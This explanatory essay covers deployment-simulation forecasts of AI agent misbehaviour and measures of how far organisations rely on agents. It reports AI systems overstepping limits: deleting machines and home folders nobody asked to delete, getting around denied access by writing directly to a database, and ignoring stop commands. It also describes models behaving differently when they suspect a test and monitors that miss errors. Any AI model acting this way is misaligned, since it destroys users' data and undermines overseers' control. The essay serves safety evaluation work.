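Replaying a chat only requires text, but an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. The developer can't let an unreleased model use live systems, because the model might cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead have a second model, the tool simulator, write the tools' results. If the new model tries to refund a customer £40, the simulator might return a message saying the refund went through, though no money moves.

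The simulator can draw on four kinds of information:

- the original session, so that an identical call gets an identical result, including any connection failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator can run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to online services

The trial used about 120,000 Codex sessions in which OpenAI staff had worked with GPT-5.4. The sessions were a random sample of those with a complete record of the code. The researchers replayed the sessions with GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

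To test realism, another copy of GPT-5.4 read the start of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

That shows only that one model couldn't distinguish the simulated results from real ones, not that the simulated results were correct. In a second, more direct check, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself and found rates of misbehaviour close to those in the real sessions.

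The original session is least useful when the new model does something the old one didn't, which is when a forecast matters most. If the shop's old agent only saved drafts and the new one tries to send them, the record contains no response from the mail server, so the simulator has to predict whether the message would have gone out or been held for staff approval.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing files

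OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, its main model in the summer of 2026. It replayed internal coding sessions with both Sol and GPT-5.5, and a monitoring model rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting cloud data without asking and switching off monitoring systems. Severity 4 covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI had not seen Sol take any.

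In the simulation, Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, though they remained rare. OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used Sol. In one case, a user asked the model to delete virtual machines (computers simulated in software) 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped their running programs and deleted working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone. OpenAI's staged test of whether a model overwrites users' data had given much less warning, since Sol scored only slightly below GPT-5.5 on it.

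OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models on 9 July. The next day, the investor Matt Shumer reported that Sol had deleted most of the files in a Mac's home folder during a cleanup task, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. Three days later, the developer Bruno Lemos reported losing an entire production database. Another developer, Joey Kudish, also lost files but had backups, according to *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Сизов, 2026).

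Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports". According to the explanation quoted by Willison (2026), the deletions mostly happened when users had given Codex full access, without the sandbox or the automatic review of risky commands. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, and deleted the home folder by mistake.

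Sottiaux called such deletions extremely rare but said the system should not behave this way even with full access. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes plans to change the model's instructions, steer users towards safer settings and add safeguards to the software around the model. OpenAI had patched the fault by 20 August, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026).

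### What the forecast missed

OpenAI correctly predicted that Sol would overreach more often than GPT-5.5 in the company's own use, and named deleted data as a possible result. It did not predict the confusion over the home folder or how many customers would lose files. OpenAI warned in the system card that the simulation did not directly measure safety outside the company.

The user reports can't confirm the forecast either. Sizov cautions that a few complaints are not statistical evidence against the model. A popular new model will also attract more complaints than an obscure one, even if it makes mistakes at the same rate. To check the forecast, OpenAI would need to know how often Sol and GPT-5.5 deleted things in customers' sessions.

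One possible reason the simulation could have missed the home-folder mistake is that OpenAI's published settings for its own use of Codex don't allow full access. If those settings applied to the replayed sessions, the simulation contained few or no examples of the conditions in which most of the deletions happened.

The mistake may also have been too rare to appear in the simulation. If a developer replayed 50,000 sessions and saw no such deletion, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 17,000. With enough users, that rate would destroy many people's files.

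The monitor may also have missed some accidents, since it relies on the model's written reasoning. That reasoning may mention a plan to get around a restriction, but an unnoticed mistake, such as confusing two folders, may leave no sign in it. The monitor can flag carelessness, but a label based on what a command deleted would not depend on whether the reasoning mentions the danger.

### Half as many flags for GPT-6 Astra

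OpenAI published the sample size for its next major model, Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both Sol and Astra. The monitor flagged behaviour of severity 3 or higher in 73 tasks (0.135%) with Sol and 34 (0.063%) with Astra, a drop of 53%.

With so few flags, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. The monitor also flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and keys, so the reduction wasn't uniform.

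Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% for the original sessions. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, 53% overstates the reduction. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had expressed suspicion, and the reduction was about 57%. That is reassuring, though a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

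OpenAI did not release the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. When test results keep a model off the market, nobody can compare them with real use. If companies hold back the models with the worst forecasts, they will rarely find out when a forecast was too pessimistic.

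### Changing the label

OpenAI says deployment simulation could predict any property of a model's behaviour after release. Its published forecasts cover misbehaviour and disallowed content. To forecast the share of irreversible actions, a developer would replay past agent sessions with the new model and simulated tools, then label each tool call as irreversible or not.

A misalignment label, like a destructive-action test, covers different actions from a count of irreversible ones. In one case the monitor flagged, a user asked Astra to add fake users to a test workspace. Astra was denied access through the normal route, so it tried to write the users directly into the database. This was a severity-3 action, but somebody could probably have deleted the fake users afterwards.

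In some ways, irreversible actions are easier to forecast. Anthropic estimates that they make up 0.8% of calls, which is common enough for them to show up in a modest sample. A labelling model can also often identify one from the call, without the reasoning behind it. But the model needs information about backups and cancellation windows, as it does when counting from logs, and a copy of the code doesn't include that information.

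OpenAI's labels also apply to the model's whole final turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. Labeling the whole turn is enough to find out whether anything went wrong, but measuring the share of irreversible actions requires a separate label for every call.

Replaying only one turn would also undercount the irreversible actions of a model that asks for approval first. Suppose the shop's new agent writes an email and asks, "Shall I send it?" The simulation ends there and records no irreversible action. In real use, the owner would often say yes and the email would go out. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but those early experiments concerned misbehaviour, which doesn't usually depend on the user's approval.

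A developer can partly correct for the simulator's bias by also replaying the same sessions with the old model. Suppose the old model's real irreversible share is 0.8%, but its simulated share is 1.0%. If the new model's simulated share is 1.5%, the developer could scale it down in the same proportion and forecast 1.2%. This assumes that the simulation inflates the share by the same proportion for both models, which is less likely the more their behaviour differs.

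People outside OpenAI could attempt a rougher version of the simulation. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. They say that using public data to forecast agents' behaviour would need separate testing. Predicting the irreversible share would require a public collection of agent sessions, rather than chats, that includes tool calls and their results.

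### How many calls a forecast needs

If every tool call were independent of the others, the number needed would be:

n = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / e)²

Here p is the expected share, e is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a share of 0.8% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the formula gives about 30,500 calls. If sampling error were the only error, an estimate from that many calls would be within 0.1 percentage points of the true share about 95% of the time.

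Calls from the same session are not independent. An agent that sends one meeting reminder will probably send more, while one that is repairing code may make fifty calls without contacting anybody. Fifty calls from one session therefore provide less information than fifty calls from different sessions. To correct for this, the developer multiplies the sample by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × r

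Here m is the number of calls per session, and r measures how similar calls in the same session are, from 0 (no more alike than any other calls) to 1 (identical). With m = 50 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 5.9 and the sample grows to about 180,000 calls. The value 0.1 is an assumption, so a developer would need to estimate r from real logs.

| Margin of error | Independent calls | Calls in sessions of 50, correlation 0.1 | Sessions |
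|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 percentage points | 1,900 | 11,200 | 225 |
| 0.2 | 7,600 | 45,000 | 900 |
| 0.1 | 30,500 | 180,000 | 3,600 |
| 0.05 | 122,000 | 719,000 | 14,400 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many calls, but a large AI company could easily collect enough. In the worst case, where calls within a session have a correlation of 1, each session would count as a single observation, and a margin of 0.1 percentage points would take about 30,500 sessions. For comparison, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks for Astra.

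A bigger sample reduces only the error due to chance. OpenAI's chat forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the simulation were off by that much, a true share of 0.8% would come out as about 0.5% or 1.2%, however many calls the developer replayed. Labelling errors would add to this error. Once the sample is reasonably large, the developer would gain more by making the simulated tools more realistic than by adding sessions.

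### What people change after release

A replay includes only the permissions that people had already given the old model. Suppose the shop's agent can only save drafts in May, and its developer uses the May sessions to forecast the share of the new model's calls that will be irreversible. The forecast is zero. In June the owner lets the agent send its own emails, and in complaints like the one about the kettle, one call in four becomes irreversible. Even a perfect simulation of the May sessions would not have predicted this.

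A model's instructions also affect how often it acts without authorisation. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks designed to tempt them into mistakes. Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests when it had no policy on asking for confirmation, and in 7.4% when it had one. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can write their own confirmation policies, so the same model could take many more irreversible actions at one company than at another.

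New products can bring kinds of work that no old session contains. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and by the end of the month had added an appendix to the system card about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on the same model. The replay of coding tasks from before the release could not show how people would use these agents. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly.

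People's habits also change as they use a model. An owner who reads every draft in the first week may stop reading them by the tenth, or start handing over larger jobs. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Changes in users' behaviour may explain part of this, but OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during those weeks, so the researchers can't separate the causes. They suggest replaying only the most recent conversations to keep forecasts closer to current use.

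Replays offer a way to isolate changes in how people use a model, which are a source of error in a safety forecast but matter most for measuring integration depth. A developer could run the same model, with the same simulated tools and labels, on sessions from before and after its release. If the irreversible share were 0.8% on the older sessions and 1.2% on the newer ones, the model could not explain the increase. Most likely, people had assigned different work or granted wider permissions.

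## Does a higher count mean deeper integration?

A rising count of irreversible actions is fair evidence that an organisation has handed more work to its agents, if its business and safeguards have stayed about the same. A low or falling count is much weaker evidence of the opposite, because an organisation can depend on agents whose actions are easy to undo or that only give advice.

The case for the count assumes that people are careful about handing over irreversible steps and do so only after agents have done well at safer work. If so, a company whose agents pay suppliers has integrated them more deeply than one whose agents only read and draft, even if both have the same number of users. The evidence for this order is indirect because it comes from surveys, product settings and usage data, which don't follow individual organisations over time.

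### What people hand over first

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give to agents. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, while 69.2% were less likely to allow deletion and 23.4% said they would never allow it. One interviewee preferred to delete things personally even when the agent had a good reason for asking.

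They cared about privacy as well as reversibility. While 23.4% would never allow deletion, 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% would never give it access to their email or other personal information. This partly fits the argument, because a leak can't be undone. But a person may need more trust to let an agent read their email than to let it delete files, and a count of irreversible actions would include only the deletions.

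Companies seem to start using agents where mistakes matter less. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. Interviewed teams said they released agents to their own staff first, because errors there do less harm and more people are available to supervise. Even when an agent served people outside the company, it usually assisted an expert who checked its output. In the survey, 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. An agent can still take an irreversible action within ten steps, as in the kettle complaint, which took only four.

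Developers have built a similar order into their products. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit project files without a check, because users can review the edits through version control. A second model checks most other actions, such as terminal commands and requests to outside services. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agent products, found browser agents that ask for approval only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Some command-line agents also ask before editing a file, although such edits are usually easy to undo.

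Usage data point the same way, but less clearly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compared Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes releasing and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. People may have moved from repairs to releases as their trust grew. However, the mix of users also changed, and a session that only checks whether a server is running counts as "operating".

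### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Individual users give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does from a human message until it next stops.) Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

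Stepping in to correct an agent works well for code, which a developer can test and repair before anyone else uses it, but badly for email, because a customer may read a wrong promise before the shop owner notices it. The rise in auto-approval therefore shows growing trust in agents doing mostly reversible work, but it doesn't show that people became equally willing to let agents handle payments and messages.

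Some of the rise may have causes other than growing trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting they wanted. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually heavy users, and may have been more trusting from the start.

Approval settings became even harder to interpret in August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. A session may now run without approval requests only because the user never changed the settings. A count of irreversible actions has an advantage because an email that reaches a customer counts the same under any default.

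### Handing over by habit or accident

There is better evidence that people hand over irreversible steps late than that they do so carefully. Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. They evidently pay attention to some decisions, but perhaps not to the ones that let an action take effect. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

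This weakens the claim that irreversible actions indicate trust, but has less effect on the claim that they indicate integration. If the shop's staff stop reading refund requests because they are bored, the agent still decides who gets a refund, and the shop has come to rely on it without anyone choosing that.

Accidents are a bigger problem for the count. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried an open-source agent called OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks before connecting it to a real one. Yue then asked it only to suggest what to delete or archive. The agent started deleting messages anyway and kept going when told to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

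Yue had handed over work in the cautious order that the argument predicts, but any messages permanently lost would have raised the count as if Yue had delegated the deletions. SmarterArticles also describes tests by researchers at Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities in which agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, though the rate in ordinary work may be quite different. Still, anyone using the count to measure integration should list unauthorised actions separately.

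### More actions, smaller share

The share of actions that are irreversible can fall while their count rises. Suppose a large retailer's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day, including 80 irreversible emails to customers. A year later they make 1,000,000 calls a day, including 4,000 such emails. The share has halved, from 0.8% to 0.4%, but the count has risen fiftyfold.

Extra reading and drafting by the agents would also lower the share, so the fall is no reason to think that the retailer relies on them less.

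The rise in the count is not enough to show deeper integration either. If the retailer sent 4,000 emails a day in both years, its agents have gone from writing 2% of them to writing all of them, and the staff who wrote the rest may have left. If the retailer's total grew from 80 emails a day to 4,000, the agents wrote every email in both years, and the retailer relies on them for the same share of the work as before. To tell these cases apart, the retailer needs to know how many emails its staff sent.

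### Better undo, deeper dependence

Better safeguards can lower the count while an organisation comes to depend more on its agents. Suppose the shop's agent deletes 50 old files a day from a drive with no backup. The shop then starts keeping permanent backups and, feeling safer, puts the agent in charge of all its records. The agent now deletes 500 files a day, and the clerk who understood the filing system takes another job. The count still drops from 50 a day to zero, because the backups make the deletions reversible.

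People seem to delegate more when they feel protected. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% were more likely to grant a permission if the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 55.1% if safeguards limited risky actions. After auto mode began blocking many dangerous actions, Claude worked nine times longer between interruptions than under the earlier default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*.

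The drop to zero reflects a real improvement, because the backups have made the agent's mistakes easier to correct. But the agent is also much harder to stop now that the clerk is gone, and the count does not reflect that.

One remedy is to keep two counts: actions that would have been irreversible without the safeguards, and actions that were irreversible despite them. In this example, both counts start at 50 a day. The first rises to 500 because the agent is doing more, and the second falls to zero because the shop is better protected. For the first count, someone has to judge what would have happened without the safeguards. This is easier for deletions than for staged website edits, many of which would never have gone live in the same form.

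### Agents that only advise

An organisation can also depend on agents that take no irreversible actions. Suppose the shop's agent only drafts plans, predicting how many kettles will sell and proposing a staff rota, while a manager places the orders and approves the shifts. If the agent stopped working in the week before Christmas, the manager might have little idea what to order or whom to call in.

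Advice can shape decisions even when an expert makes the final choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Since the agent's preference was random, the analysts' own preferences cannot explain so much agreement.

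The trial measured influence, which is not quite the same as dependence, because the analysts might have done the work well alone but made different choices. But if a company's analysts follow an agent's advice that often, the company's decisions partly depend on the agent, even though people carry them all out.

A supporter of the count could reply by also recording the irreversible actions that people take on an agent's advice. The manager might note, for each order, whether the agent recommended it and whether the manager changed the quantity. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests something similar for AI companies, a survey of how AI was involved each time a high-stakes research decision comes up. Such records are less reliable than a log of tool calls, because people may not know how much the advice influenced them. Without these records, the count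 of agents' own actions is still useful, but a count of zero can't show that an organisation could manage without its agents.

### A thousand notices and one transfer

Suppose one company's agent sends 1,000 calendar notices a month, while another's makes a single irrevocable transfer of £200,000. The first company's count is 1,000 times the second's, but most people would worry far more about a mistake in the transfer.

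Weighting payments by value helps compare the stakes, but it doesn't show which company is more integrated. The transfer could be a one-off that the finance director watched from start to finish. The notices may be how 200 employees know where to be each morning. If so, losing the agent would disrupt the whole company. The number of notices may therefore be a better measure of integration than the value of the transfer, which is another reason to report messages and payments separately.

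### Agents' fraction of all irreversible actions

Several of these problems arise because the count covers only what agents do. Comparing an agent's emails with all the emails an organisation sends avoids this, and the same comparison works for other irreversible actions:

agent fraction = irreversible actions by agents / irreversible actions by people, agents and other software

Unlike the irreversible share, the agent fraction leaves out reads and drafts. It is a suggestion based on the objections above, not an established measure.

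Suppose the shop starts paying refunds by bank transfer and treats them as irreversible, because it can't get the money back unless the customer agrees. Staff pay some refunds, and the agent pays others. A program with fixed rules refunds any order that a customer cancels before dispatch.

| Refunds paid by | January | June | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 700 | 1,400 | 200 |
| Fixed-rule program | 200 | 400 | 200 |
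| Agent | 100 | 200 | 600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Agent fraction | 10% | 10% | 60% |

A faulty batch of kettles doubles the number of refunds in June. The agent's count doubles too, but its fraction stays at 10% because the shop divides the work as before. By December, the total is back to normal and the agent pays 60% of the refunds. That higher fraction reflects a change in how the shop works, which a reader with only the count couldn't tell apart from a change in the number of refunds.

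To calculate the fraction, the shop would need:

- the bank's list of every refund, including any missing from the agent's log
- separate logins for the agent, the program and each member of staff, because a refund the agent pays with an employee's password would look like the employee's own
- a record of who or what prepared each refund, who approved it, and whether they changed it
- a note of any refund that a customer later returned

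The record of approvals can change the agent fraction a lot. Suppose the agent prepared 500 of the 1,400 refunds that staff paid in June, and staff approved all 500 unchanged. The agent fraction is 10% if the shop attributes each refund to whoever released the money, and 35% if it attributes each refund to whoever decided on it.

Hsu and colleagues likewise argue that if approvals at a financial firm are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy gives it. They suggest looking at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. A firm can also submit a deliberately wrong proposal, such as a refund of £400 instead of £40, to see whether the reviewer notices. The system should be set to block the payment either way.

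Dividing by all irreversible actions also makes the measure less sensitive to some safeguards. If the shop introduces backups that protect every deletion, whoever makes it, deletions no longer count in either the top or the bottom of the fraction. But a safeguard that applies only to agents, such as an outbox for their messages, can still lower the fraction without reducing the shop's reliance on them.

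The fraction also has weaknesses. If the agent starts sending reminders that nobody sent before, it does 100% of that work on the first day, even though the shop managed without reminders the week before. The shop would also need a separate fraction for each kind of action, because thousands of emails would outweigh a few hundred refunds in a combined fraction.

Researchers have proposed or published several similar measures. Stein wants financial authorities to track a share of all transactions that would be close to the agent fraction for payments. Anthropic now measures how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase, according to GRC Report's *Anthropic's Latest Findings Point to a Growing Governance Challenge Inside AI Development*. That figure doesn't show who decided to release the code,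 so it could stay the same even if Anthropic let agents make the releases as well.

### Running time, permissions and life without the agent

Running time measures how long people leave an agent alone, not how far its effects reach. TinyFish compares two agents: a coding agent that opens forty files before a person reviews its work, and a purchasing agent that spends money in four steps. The coding agent works more independently, but the purchasing agent's effects are harder to stop. Running time also depends on the product's settings. Claude began to work nine times longer between interruptions mainly because the software asked fewer questions, not because people had given it nine times as much work.

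The breadth of an agent's permissions shows what it could do, including things it hasn't done yet. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a score that sorts an agent's registered tools into four severity classes and gives each class a weight. By design, the score excludes how often the agent calls each tool, so an agent that has never paid a refund scores the same as one with the same tools that pays 600 a month. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* describes a way to score an agent's impact and oversight from its code, without running the agent. Organisations can use measures like these to spot risks before anything goes wrong, but the measures can miss access that nobody meant to grant, such as the key that the PocketOS agent found on a user's computer.

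An agent with fewer permissions can also run for longer. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. Another agent may have many tools but ask its user for guidance throughout.

The time an organisation would need to get back to normal work without its agents is the most direct measure of how hard they are to stop. Suppose two shops each receive 100 complaints a day, and an agent settles 90 of them. Both agents have the same tools, run for the same time and send the same number of emails. In the first shop, the staff who used to handle complaints now work in the warehouse and could return the next day. In the second, those staff have left. The remaining staff could handle 40 complaints a day with overtime, and hiring and training enough people would take 15 working days.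 By then, 900 complaints would be waiting. The first shop would need one day to be ready to work without its agent and the second would need 15, although the other measures would be identical.

A shop could measure this by switching the agent off during a quiet week, although a short test might not show what happens once staff tire of working overtime. The result can also change over time even if the agent's work stays the same. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work may lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors. Complaints staff could similarly forget which suppliers accept returns, and new staff may never learn this.

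The time needed to adjust to working without an agent does not measure the lasting effects of its past actions. The first shop could replace its agent within a day and still have to honour 1,000 promises of a free kettle.

| Measure | What it can detect that the others may miss | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count of irreversible actions | How many lasting effects agents have caused | Reliance on advice or on reversible work |
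| Agent fraction | Irreversible work moving from people to agents | Growth in the total number of lasting effects |
| Running time | Long unsupervised work, even if it changes nothing outside | Quick actions with serious effects |
| Breadth of permissions | Access that an agent has not yet used | How much work the agent does |
| Time needed to work without the agent | Lost skills and staff, and reliance on advice | Promises, payments and leaks that outlast the agent |

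Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that no single metric is enough to track the automation of AI research, and recommend using several together. For the shop, the most informative combination might be the agent fraction and the time needed to replace the agent. If the agent pays 60% of refunds all year but the replacement time grows from one day to 15, the shop has become more dependent on the agent without giving it a larger share of the refunds.
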